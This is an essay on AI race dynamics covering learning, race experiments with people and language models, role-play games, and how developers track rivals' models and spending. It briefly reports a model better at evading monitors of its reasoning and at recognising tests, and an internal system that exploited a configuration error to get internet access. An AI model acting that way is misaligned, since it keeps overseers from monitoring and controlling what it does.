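Dekel and Gul, like some other game theorists, are dissatisfied with attempts to justify Nash equilibrium by what players know. In *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, they object partly to the assumption of a common prior. Fudenberg and Levine defend Nash equilibrium on other grounds, writing that most economists now think players reach it through learning, imitation or evolution rather than by calculating it. For example, commuters can't work out what millions of other drivers will do, but by trial and error they settle into a pattern in which nobody can save time by changing routes. Traffic engineers assume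 such a pattern when they predict traffic flows.

In the simplest model of such learning, *fictitious play*, each player counts its rival's past actions and chooses the best response to their frequencies. For example, a high-cost developer would pace if its rival had paced in more than half of the earlier rounds. If both players eventually stop changing their actions, those actions form a Nash equilibrium. Which equilibrium they reach depends on how they began, so two developers with a history of racing would keep racing.

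Bernheim objected in 1984 that repetition cannot justify equilibrium. If players know they will meet again, their meetings together form a larger game, and they may act now to influence what others do later. This objection is especially strong for AI, where a few large developers watch each other closely. Unlike a commuter, whose change of route has no effect on how others drive tomorrow, a developer that paces its development today may well affect whether its rival does the same.

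People also learn at very different speeds. Fudenberg and Levine contrast the Federal Reserve's four decades of learning with the attacks of September 11, 2001. Airlines had long told passengers to cooperate with hijackers, and cooperation usually ended peacefully. The passengers on United Airlines Flight 93 heard by telephone that hijackers had crashed other planes that morning, and they attacked their own hijackers within 29 minutes of the takeover. Fudenberg and Levine say that equilibrium predictions are poor when people face an unfamiliar or complex situation or have had too little time to learn about it.

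On this account, an equilibrium prediction should be most reliable for decisions that developers make often and whose results they see quickly, such as what to charge for access to their models. Developers order compute less often and wait longer to see the results. Deciding whether to deploy a system that could end the race offers almost no chance to learn.

Equilibrium is also a useful benchmark, even where developers are unlikely to reach it. If an agreement is not an equilibrium, at least one developer has a reason to break it, even if everyone expects the others to comply. The models differ in how much they depend on what developers expect of each other. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a country would pause whatever its rival did if losing control were bad enough, so it needs to understand only its own payoffs. Where both racing and pausing are equilibria, it also has to know what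 the other country expects it to do. Fudenberg and Koh's ceiling on a visible race holds whichever equilibrium developers expect, but it depends on their confidence in each other's rationality.

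## Experiments and role-played races

An experimenter can give players exactly the knowledge that a theory assumes and test whether they play as it predicts. In races and contests, they often don't, even when they can see everything their rivals have done.

### A race in full view

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, pairs of people played rival companies. In every round, both chose at the same moment between safe development, which moved their company one step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 0.2 chance of ending after the fifth and after each later one. Whoever had gone further then won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Unsafe development also earned more points along the way:

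| Points per round to the player choosing | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

At the end, a winner that had been unsafe in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing all its points, depending on the treatment. A winner that had been unsafe in a third of the rounds faced a third of that risk. A loser faced no risk and kept the points it had earned.

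In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who are always safe get 59 points each. Two who are always unsafe can expect 61 points each if the maximum risk is 10%, 27 if it is 60%, and 7 if it is 90%. At the two higher risks, both do better by being safe. But a player who makes a single unsafe move against a rival who is always safe breaks the tie between them and can expect 99 points, even when the maximum risk is 90%.

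The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and their main analysis covers 338 of them. Participants could earn bonuses of up to £5. After each round, each player saw the other's choice, points, progress and accumulated risk. Neither player knew how long the race would last.

The paper also works out the Nash equilibria of a simplified game with four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move, one starting safe and the other unsafe. In equilibrium, both players are unsafe throughout when the maximum risk is 10% or 60%, and safe throughout when it is 90%. From the second round on, the participants chose unsafe development 64% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. They knew all the payoffs and past moves, so a lack of that information can't explain why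 they chose unsafe development equally often at 60% and 90%. But they still had to guess each other's plans, and they could use many more than four strategies.

Even the higher rate in the low-risk treatment may not be a response to risk. The researchers added that treatment after seeing how people had played in the other two, and South Africans made up 69% of its participants, compared with 23% and 43% in the others. The difference in rates is no longer statistically significant once the analysis controls for nationality and other personal characteristics.

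The rival's last move mattered more. If a player had been safe in the previous round, an unsafe move by the rival in that round multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

The effect in the paper's title is smaller and less certain. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step behind would raise a 50% chance of an unsafe choice to 57%. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out what the player did in the first round. After a round in which the player had been unsafe, being behind made another unsafe choice slightly less likely. A simpler analysis that estimates one effect across all situations also points to fewer unsafe choices by players who were behind. Players fell behind because they had made fewer unsafe moves than their rivals, so it is hard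 to separate the effect of their position from the sort of players they were. The researchers looked for these patterns after the data had failed to support their preregistered predictions that people would be safer at 90% than at 60% and that their attitude to risk would affect their choices.

The experiment is therefore better evidence that people act recklessly when they see a rival doing so than that people take more risks when they are behind. It also leaves out the shared catastrophe central to most AI race models, since a setback hurt only the winner, who stood to lose a few pounds.

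### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse*, published the following month, gave the same game to seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each playing against itself. The share of unsafe choices for people and for five of the models was:

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium of the simplified game | 100% | 100% | 0% |
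| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The other two models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, played unsafe 22% and 33% of the time over the first five rounds. Opus 5 played unsafe in almost every round at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest. Its average of a third suggests that it was nearly always safe at the 60% risk too. If so, in every treatment it chose the policy that was better for both players, which neither the people nor the equilibrium strategies did.

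GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human players on these averages, but a rival's last move, which was by far the best predictor of what people would do next, was a poor predictor of what GPT-5.4-nano would do. People also differed from one another far more than copies of most models did. When the researchers sorted all the players' opening rounds into eleven common patterns, they found people in every pattern, while every Claude Opus 5 player followed one of two.

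The models' choices depended heavily on how the researchers described the company's executive. The share of unsafe choices was 50 to 98 percentage points higher with the most risk-loving description than with the most cautious one. Among people, measured willingness to take risks predicted almost nothing about how they played.

In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither showed the steady rise in risk that some race models predict as more developers join. The test is weak, however, because the points available in each round also changed with the number of players, and each combination of model, risk and group size had only ten races.

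A model may also fail to keep track of the game. The researchers tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model than most of those in the comparison. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. The researchers did not run this test on the seven models in the comparison, so it is unclear how much of those models' play was strategic. Simulations like this are inexpensive to run, but they can't yet replace experiments on people, let alone evidence about developers.

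### Patent races in the laboratory

Older experiments tested the patent races described earlier, which involve no choice about safety. Zizzo's *Racing with Uncertainty* tested Harris and Vickers's model of the same name. As mentioned earlier, leaders did not outspend close followers. Spending also mostly did not respond to the gap between players as the model predicted, and a widening gap did not leave the leader racing more or less alone. Tied players did spend more near the finish, as predicted, but players generally spent more as they advanced, whatever the gap. Zizzo concluded that the evidence gave the theory only limited support.

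Kassab and Xie had more success with a race based on the one by Fudenberg and colleagues, in which players take zero, one or two steps per period. They added a spillover, so that when both players invest, each gains an extra step from the other's research. In theory, tied players should both sprint, and a follower two or more steps behind should still quit.

As predicted, participants' average effort was highest for tied players, lower for leaders and lowest for followers. But players also wasted money in races where one of them started ahead. The theory predicts no waste in such races, so some followers presumably kept competing. Play moved closer to the prediction in the second half of each ten-race session. This supports the view that people learn to play the equilibrium, though a frontier developer might not have ten races in which to learn.

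Kassab and Xie also describe a 2005 experiment by Silipo in which players could choose to do their research jointly. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who started apart, but they tended to stop cooperating as they neared the finish. The theory predicted this. The result gives some reason to doubt that developers would coordinate their pace until the end, although Silipo's players had a prize to win and no disaster to avoid.

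They also summarise an experiment by Breitmoser and co-authors (2010), in which people responded less to changes in the race's costs and prizes than equilibrium predicts. A theory in which players choose better options more often than worse ones, but sometimes make mistakes, described their behaviour well.

### Hiding and revealing costs

All of these races had complete information. Contest experiments address private costs more directly, because the experimenter can run the same contest with costs hidden and with costs revealed.

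In one such experiment, groups of two or four players bid for a prize of 120 points, and a higher bid improved a player's chance of winning. In some contests, all players knew that they had the same cost per unit of effort. In others, their costs differed, and players could see either everyone's costs or only their own. In theory, a player in a two-player contest should bid less against a rival of unknown cost than against one known to have the same cost, but there was no detectable difference in bids between the three conditions at any level of cost. In four-player contests, players with high costs bid more when they knew that everyone's costs were equal, as theory predicts. When costs differed, they bid almost the same whether or not they could see the others' costs.

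Players in every condition bid more than the equilibrium amount, as is common in contest experiments. *Valuation Structure in Incomplete Information Contests* reports the same excess in contests that the biggest spender always wins, along with a mixture of very timid and very aggressive spending. When the prize's value was uncertain and at least partly the same for everyone, players often spent more than they could expect the prize to be worth if they won. Developers bidding for a future AI market of unknown size are in a similar position, but their investors have much more reason to prevent overspending than a participant has to save a few dollars.

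Players may not be doing the calculations that the theory assumes. In *Sequential Contests with Incomplete Information*, Brookins, Matros and Tzachrista had one player invest before the other, under complete and incomplete information about the value of the prize. Simple rules of thumb described the participants' behaviour better than the theory did.

In auctions, by contrast, Andreoni, Che and Kim (2005), in *Asymmetric Information about Rivals' Types in Standard Auctions*, varied what bidders knew about their rivals and found strong support for the predicted changes in bidding. But the contest experiments are probably a better guide to AI races, because AI developers pay for their compute whether they win or lose, while only the winner pays in a standard auction.

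Information can also change behaviour when theory predicts it won't. In an experiment reported in *Information disclosure in contests with endogenous entry* (Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin, 2019), participants chose between entering a contest and taking a fixed payment, and those who entered then chose how much to invest. In theory, telling entrants how many others had entered should not have affected total investment, but it raised total investment strongly when the fixed payment was large.

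Experiments in which players control what rivals learn about them are perhaps more relevant to developers. In one contest, players chose whether rivals would see their spending, and they hid the vast majority of it. As theory had predicted, bidders in a series of procurement auctions disguised their costs more often when they knew that the organiser would publish every bid before the next auction than when it would publish only the winning one. A rule that makes developers' choices visible could likewise lead them to make less revealing choices.

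### Testing the effect of disclosure on safety

None of the experiments above tests whether disclosing capabilities makes a race more dangerous, as Armstrong and colleagues predicted, or often safer, as Emery-Xu and colleagues predicted. The contests that varied information gave players no choice about safety, and players in the AI race game could always see each other's progress.

With only a small change to the race game, experimenters could hide the rival's progress and choices from half of the pairs and compare how often each half acted unsafely. To test the models themselves, they would give each player a random capability at the start and let some pairs see both capabilities, some only their own and some neither. Both players would also have to lose their winnings after a setback. Even then, the result would show how people respond to information they know is accurate, which developers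 seldom have about each other.

### Role-played races

Role-play allows for bluffing, theft and broken promises, which most laboratory games leave out. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 games of Intelligence Rising, an exercise about the race to build radically transformative AI, which they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Typically 8 to 12 people formed four teams, which represented the US and Chinese governments and two technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, which covered two years, a team chose up to two policies and divided its research effort between projects, and a facilitator then worked out the results.

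Teams committed to their moves each turn without seeing what the others were doing. They could also keep a policy or research project secret afterwards, and the facilitator then resolved it in private. A team might therefore know what its rivals had announced but not how far they had got or whether they were keeping an agreement.

Secrecy led to spying in most games. Governments, and sometimes companies, hacked their rivals to find hidden projects and steal the results. Whether a secret project succeeded often depended on who was better at hacking. What teams learned seldom reassured them, and in quite a few games the trailing side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. This fits Tan's warning about monitoring near the finish.

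Even when all research was public, the companies almost always raced to advance as quickly as possible. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that a military build-up could be less destabilising than one of hacking power. They suggest one possible reason is that other teams could see a military build-up but often couldn't see a build-up of hacking power. Another is that players seemed to regard hacking as a less serious breach of the rules than using troops, and so were readier to do it.

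In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or to build the technology jointly, the facilitator privately asked each team whether it would comply or try to cheat. Cheating was easier if the teams had put little work into verification. Usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated. Companies also told governments how important safety was while neglecting it themselves, and teams rarely prioritized setting up audits that might have exposed this.

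These games can reveal moves that a modeller has overlooked, but they can't show how often real governments or companies would make them. The facilitators helped to design the game, judged what happened in it and wrote the paper. They filled in their standard record for only 17 of the 43 games. Some of the patterns also follow from the rules. For instance, the designers arranged for companies to outrun governments that did not act early, and inviting players to cheat in private will produce more cheating than leaving them to think of it themselves. Many of the players already worked in AI or AI governance, or were training to, which made their moves better informed but not typical.

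In almost every game, when a team was about to deploy the most advanced AI, the facilitator offered it the option of waiting because of safety concerns. No team waited, although many of the players knew the risks well. But the choice usually came near the last turn, when the facilitator would roll dice to decide whether the system was safe and then end the game. Waiting would probably have lost the team its chance to win, while deploying put no later turns at risk.

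## How developers learn what rivals' models can do

A developer can try a rival's new model on the day it comes out. For unreleased models, it depends on what the rival publishes, what journalists discover and what staff tell their friends.

### Trying the released model

In the autumn of 2024, OpenAI's leaders learned from internal benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing models) that an Anthropic model had edged ahead of theirs at writing computer code, The Information reported. They had been warned in July, when Cursor, a coding start-up that OpenAI had funded, made Anthropic's Claude the default model in its product.

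A developer's own tests of a rival's model can be more useful than published scores, because the developer chooses tasks it cares about and knows exactly how it ran them. It also sees what the rival charges and how fast the model runs. But it can't tell from these tests how the rival trained the model, or whether the rival has a better one it hasn't released.

Google's Gemini 3 caused a bigger alarm a year later. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned staff in a memo to expect a rough period. According to The Decoder, the memo followed reports that Google had overtaken OpenAI in the way it develops models, so Altman was reacting to news about Google's methods as well as to the product. Palazzolo, in *Why OpenAI Should Worry About Google’s Pretraining Prowess*, thought the methods might worry Altman most. (Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from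 huge amounts of text and other data.)

Altman then declared a "code red". According to the newsletter *AI Roundup 147*, OpenAI shelved work on advertising, shopping agents and a personal assistant to concentrate on ChatGPT. This looks like the extra effort that some race models predict when a gap between rivals closes. However, Fortune (2025) also reported that Gemini had reached 650 million monthly users, so Altman may have worried about losing customers as much as about capability.

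### Why a benchmark score can mislead

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, shows how much a score can depend on things other than the model. It consists of simple games that come without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the score for each level as

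$$\min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{\text{human's actions}}{\text{model's actions}}\right)^2\right)$$

A model that completes every level in twice as many moves as the human baseline scores 25%, and halving its moves would raise its score to 100%. At launch, people could solve every game, but all frontier models scored below 1%.

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% in ARC Prize's testing. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes ARC Prize's two results for the model, which were 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, at a cost of about $4,100, and 70.3% on the standard setup, at about $24,200.

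ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference between the standard and adapted test setups. In the standard setup, every developer's model gets the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also saves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize uses the standard setup to compare models under the same conditions and the adapted setup to see how well a model does with the features its developer built for it.

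The earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the other. Its score on the standard setup fell as low as 17.5%, depending on which reasoning setting the testers chose.

A rival that wants to know what OpenAI's customers can do with a model should look at the higher figure. The lower figure allows a cleaner comparison between models, but it puts those that rely on their saved reasoning at a disadvantage.

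The choice of setup can reverse a ranking. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI's researchers wrote in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that they were "puzzled". When they ran Sol again with saved reasoning and condensed conversations, it scored 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

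Anthropic had a comfortable lead on the official scores, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model such a lead lets a developer take more precautions. Anthropic was slightly behind on OpenAI's scores. It could have tested Sol with the settings OpenAI used, since any customer could turn them on, so it was less likely to be misled than someone who read only the leaderboard.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted such general settings as fair but ruled out software written for the benchmark. In one test that supports this distinction, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-made setup scored 97.1% on a game that was already known and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

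ARC-AGI-3 could separate the leading developers for only a few months. In March they all scored close to zero. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100% (in the adapted setup), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. Nobody can judge the size of a lead from scores this close to the maximum. The benchmark still separated these three developers from others, such as xAI, whose Grok 4.7 scored 10%.

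Developers also choose which scores to advertise. OpenAI put the 99.9% in the opening paragraphs of its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. A rival could easily have found the lower score, though, because ARC Prize published both the same day, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out.

Zvi thought OpenAI had picked its charts for GPT-6.2 to flatter the model. The first chart made Fable 5.2 look very expensive, apparently by using its costliest setting, and some charts left out other companies' models. The independent tester Artificial Analysis found Fable 5.2 ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on that setting and level with it on the next one down. Scores also can't show whether people will like using a model. At Every, a company that tried Astra before its release, nobody on the 30-person team loved it.

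A model's training data may also have included the questions. Truong, Wang and colleagues recount in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. To reduce this risk, ARC Prize reports top scores only on questions it keeps at least partly private, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

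Private questions make it harder for outsiders to check what a test measures, and some companies that run private benchmarks also sell services to the developers they rank. The questions may not stay private, because testers usually have to send them to the developer's servers, where the developer can keep a copy. Truong and colleagues raise this risk for benchmark makers, but it applies equally to a developer that tests a rival's model. For example, when OpenAI runs its internal coding benchmark on Claude, it may be giving Anthropic the questions.

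### System cards and papers

Developers usually publish a *system card* with each major model, a long document about its safety tests and risks. Rivals can learn things from it that they could not easily learn by using the model. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reviews the card for GPT-6.2, in which OpenAI disclosed that its staff had been using the models internally and that, in some tests, Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its written reasoning. OpenAI also called Astra the first model it had released that met its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which leaves open whether an unreleased model had met the threshold earlier.

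A system card's reliability depends on the tests behind it. Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, so it may behave differently in ordinary use. Developers usually publish a card when they release the model, so rivals get little advance warning.

A developer may publish a result that its rivals have already worked out for themselves. In 2022, DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide compute between a larger model and more training data. People at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew them, according to Buck and Anders in *How useful is the information you get*, a 2026 post from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

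A developer can also overestimate what its rivals know. OpenAI was at first secretive about training models to reason at length before answering, one of the most important advances of recent years. Buck and Anders heard that OpenAI had wrongly assumed the other companies already knew about the method.

### Leaks, gossip and departing staff

On March 26, 2026, Fortune told Anthropic that anyone could search a store of its unpublished web files. The store held close to 3,000 files, including a draft announcement of a new model, Claude Mythos. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the draft described Mythos as larger than Anthropic's Opus models, expensive to run and not ready for general release. Anthropic had finished training Mythos, and wrote that it scored far higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on tests of coding, academic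 reasoning and cybersecurity. Anthropic thought Mythos was well ahead of every other model in cybersecurity.

Anthropic blamed human error for the leak and confirmed that early customers were already testing the model. A rival had some reason to take the draft seriously, because Anthropic had not meant to show it to anyone yet. But it was still advertising, and the passages Nolan quotes compare Mythos with other models without giving scores.

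The leak probably gave rivals a few weeks' notice at most. Buck and Anders note that Anthropic published its evaluation results for Mythos about a month after it began using the model internally, and by the time of the leak the company had already given some customers access.

Developers sometimes reveal an unreleased model on purpose. In Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described "Spud" as a new pretrained model that would be better at much harder problems. Rivals could not check this claim. The article also asks whether developers now call their models dangerous to advertise how powerful they are.

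Rivals may also read too much into early news. People were arguing about GPT-6 Astra while OpenAI was still testing it internally. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, took it as evidence that the singularity, or runaway technological change, had arrived. Marcus accused people who argued like this of judging a whole by some of its parts in *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*.

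Much of what developers know about each other probably comes from conversation. Buck and Anders write that some AI companies are good at tracking rumours about their competitors, and that Buck often hears gossip about one company from friends at another. Most researchers he knows through AI safety tell him only what their employers would approve of, but others occasionally let slip what sound like important secrets.

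An employee who moves to a rival could bring much more. Companies keep some secrets within particular teams, but Buck and Anders estimate that a technical employee still learns more than half of what the chief executive knows and a well-connected outsider doesn't. Confidentiality agreements restrict what former staff can pass on, but it is hard to know how much they reveal anyway, because neither they nor their new employers have any reason to publicise a breach. Their knowledge also stops on the day they leave, and goes out of date faster as progress speeds up.

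### How far internal models are ahead

Developers have kept some models to themselves for most of a year. Buck and Anders give the figures for the first three models below, and press coverage from November 2026 describes the other two.

| Model | Delay | What outsiders saw first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About 7 months from the end of pretraining to release | ChatGPT, which then ran on a weaker model |
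| o1 | About 10 months from the first known version to release | Press reports about a project called Q* |
| Claude Mythos | About 1 month from internal use to published test results | The leaked draft |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI held it back | GPT-6.1 Sol, from the same series |
| Research version of Claude | Unreleased in late November 2026 | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis |

The deployment lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model occurs in practice. When ChatGPT prompted Google to declare a "code red" in late 2022, Google was reacting to a model that OpenAI had already surpassed. OpenAI had finished pretraining GPT-4 about three months before ChatGPT came out.

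Buck and Anders thought this gap had since narrowed. They estimated that, for someone trying to make AI go well, a job inside a frontier developer was worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Most of the advantage came from knowing how the company trains its models to behave safely. Knowledge of capabilities added little, because competition was pushing companies to release models soon after training and testing them. AI company staff whom Buck asked gave similar estimates, although he had not done a proper survey.

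The estimate also gives a rough idea of what rivals don't know, since an employee of one company is an outsider to the others. But it compares employees with Buck, who talks to people at AI companies all the time, so an ordinary reader of the news would be further behind.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) warned in April that AI companies were becoming less transparent as their models became more powerful. In November, an Axios investigation drew on more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Many employees of the two companies doubted that their most powerful models could be made safe to release, and some wanted to stop training new ones, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* described the unreleased models as reportedly far more capable than the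 public ones.

Axios did not name these people, and "far more capable" is not a measurement, but there was other evidence. An Anthropic mathematician had just used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and an unreleased OpenAI model had helped to prove hundreds of other results. Anyone with the right skills or software can check a proof without access to the model, so a developer can't fake such a result. But a proof does not show how often the model fails or how much the work cost.

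OpenAI disclosed on November 18 that it now held models back when it needed more time, and gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen* (2026). An attentive rival might have suspected this earlier, because ARC Prize had tested Astra, Sol and Luna versions of GPT-6 but at the end of September listed only a Sol version of GPT-6.1. The rival could not have told from this whether the missing Astra was dangerous, disappointing or just late.

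These events weaken one part of Buck and Anders's argument, that competition would keep shortening the gap unless one company got so far ahead that it no longer needed to release its best models. By November, two close competitors both had much stronger models that they had not released, at least partly for safety reasons. The gap can be large even when companies release models often, because they can hold back better ones.

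Their estimate of 2.5 months may still be about right, but capabilities now improve more in that time, as they warned would happen once progress sped up. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a similar setup, and ARC Prize lists the two models only eight weeks apart. Someone whose information was 2.5 months old in early September would not have heard of either.

### What rivals know before the public does

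A frontier developer can learn something about its rivals from its own unreleased models. If it has made a big advance, competitors with similar methods and as much compute may well have done the same. The Axios report therefore probably surprised people inside Anthropic and OpenAI less than it surprised the public.

Rivals may also get access to a model before the public does. Anthropic initially gave Mythos to about 50 partners so that they could strengthen their defences against cyberattacks. Big Technology names Google and Microsoft among them, so Google, one of Anthropic's closest competitors, could use the model when the public could not. It is unclear whether the people who build Google's own models were allowed to use it.

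Rumours can reach well-connected people months before they reach the newspapers. The commentator Andrew Curran said that attitudes among people he knew at AI developers began to change in June 2026, partly because of what they saw in internal tests. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, which quotes him, cautions that this was only his personal experience. If he was right, people in his position knew of the change roughly five months before Axios published its report.

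Even so, insiders misjudge rivals, and sometimes their own products. Buck and Anders recall that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, was much better than most people expected, including employees of American AI companies. Gossip between friends in San Francisco probably reveals less about DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou, than about local companies. ChatGPT's success surprised even the people who built it.

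A rival's decisions can be harder to discover than its models. Infobae reported that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after an internal system exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. A competitor that first read about the pause in November would have learned of it at least a month after OpenAI resumed training.

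## How developers learn what rivals spend

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic made its accounts available to the public, including rivals such as OpenAI. They appeared in its S-1, the registration statement that a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. Until then, rivals had to piece together Anthropic's costs from leaks, suppliers' filings and estimates, as they still must for OpenAI.

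### What Anthropic's prospectus revealed

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, almost four times as much as a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) divides the bill by use:

| Use of compute, first half of 2026 | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $2.38 billion | 27% |
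| Free access to Claude | At most $0.64 billion | 7% |
| Training, research and internal use | At least $5.93 billion | 66% |

The first figure comes from the accounts. Tom's Hardware estimated the other two, because Anthropic runs its chips as one shared pool and did not disclose how it divides them between training, research and customers. A rival can see that research takes about two-thirds of Anthropic's compute, but not what any one model cost to train.

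Anthropic's amended S-1 of November 2 added third-quarter figures. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports compute spending of $18.8 billion in the first nine months of the year, which puts third-quarter spending at almost $9.9 billion. About half of that went on compute bought at short notice. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that this compute cost significantly more than the same capacity under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic usually orders compute 12 to 18 months ahead, but demand had exceeded what it ordered.

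The filing also shows that Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum sums whether or not it uses their chips, but that from early 2027 it can cancel its largest contract for Nvidia chips, with SpaceX, on 90 days' notice. Most of its contracts are therefore closer to Loury's patent race, in which a new competitor makes each company spend less, than to Lee and Wilde's.

Some outside estimates of Anthropic's costs had been far off. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, had estimated the company's gross margin in the second quarter at about 44%, which implies that delivering the product cost 56 cents per dollar of revenue. According to Tom's Hardware, serving customers cost about 15 cents per dollar in the first half of the year, or 34 cents with marketing and partners' fees included. PitchBook may have counted costs that Anthropic's accounts put elsewhere. But a rival that believed the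 estimate would have greatly underestimated Anthropic's room to cut prices.

OpenAI had filed its own draft confidentially in June, a week after Anthropic. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut* reported that investors did not expect OpenAI to list before 2027. OpenAI's executives could therefore read Anthropic's costs in October, but Anthropic's executives could not read OpenAI's. In some of the investment models, a developer can benefit from revealing its costs even if its rivals do not, but Anthropic revealed its costs to raise money. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq in November. It will now have to publish results regularly.

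### Why totals for future spending disagreed

Anthropic's October filing left blank the total it had agreed to spend in future, the number many readers wanted most, and omitted third-quarter revenue. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) traced the empty table of contractual obligations back through five confidential amendments to the first draft. When Anthropic (2026) announced that draft on June 1, it gave no figures.

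Journalists calculated their own totals. Reuters and The Wall Street Journal used leaked drafts, in reports that appear in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026). Fortune and MarketWatch used the public filing, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026) and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Tom's Hardware also used the public filing.

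| Count | Total | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters, September 29 | At least $518 billion | Six partners |
| The Wall Street Journal's figures, later draft | Over $600 billion | About $450 billion of cloud contracts, plus chips leased through Broadcom |
| Fortune, October filing | $542–567 billion | $417 billion of agreements, plus capacity reserved for 2028–2031 |
| MarketWatch, October filing | Up to $807 billion | Commitments and possible spending |
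| Tom's Hardware, October filing | $782–807 billion | Every named deal, whether a minimum, a maximum or an estimate |
| Anthropic, November 2 | $895.4 billion | Signed purchases and leases, without deals that have no fixed amount |

Reuters' figures for the six partners add up to $518 billion: Broadcom $161.2 billion, Google $111.1 billion, Amazon $110 billion, Elon Musk's xAI $84.5 billion, Microsoft $31.4 billion and AMD $20 billion. Anthropic cannot easily get out of the payments to Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which make up 80% of the total, but the xAI figure is the most it might pay under a deal it could largely cancel, and the AMD figure is an expected amount. By October the maximum for xAI, now part of SpaceX, had risen to $120.5 billion. The later counts also included about $86 billion for two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda.

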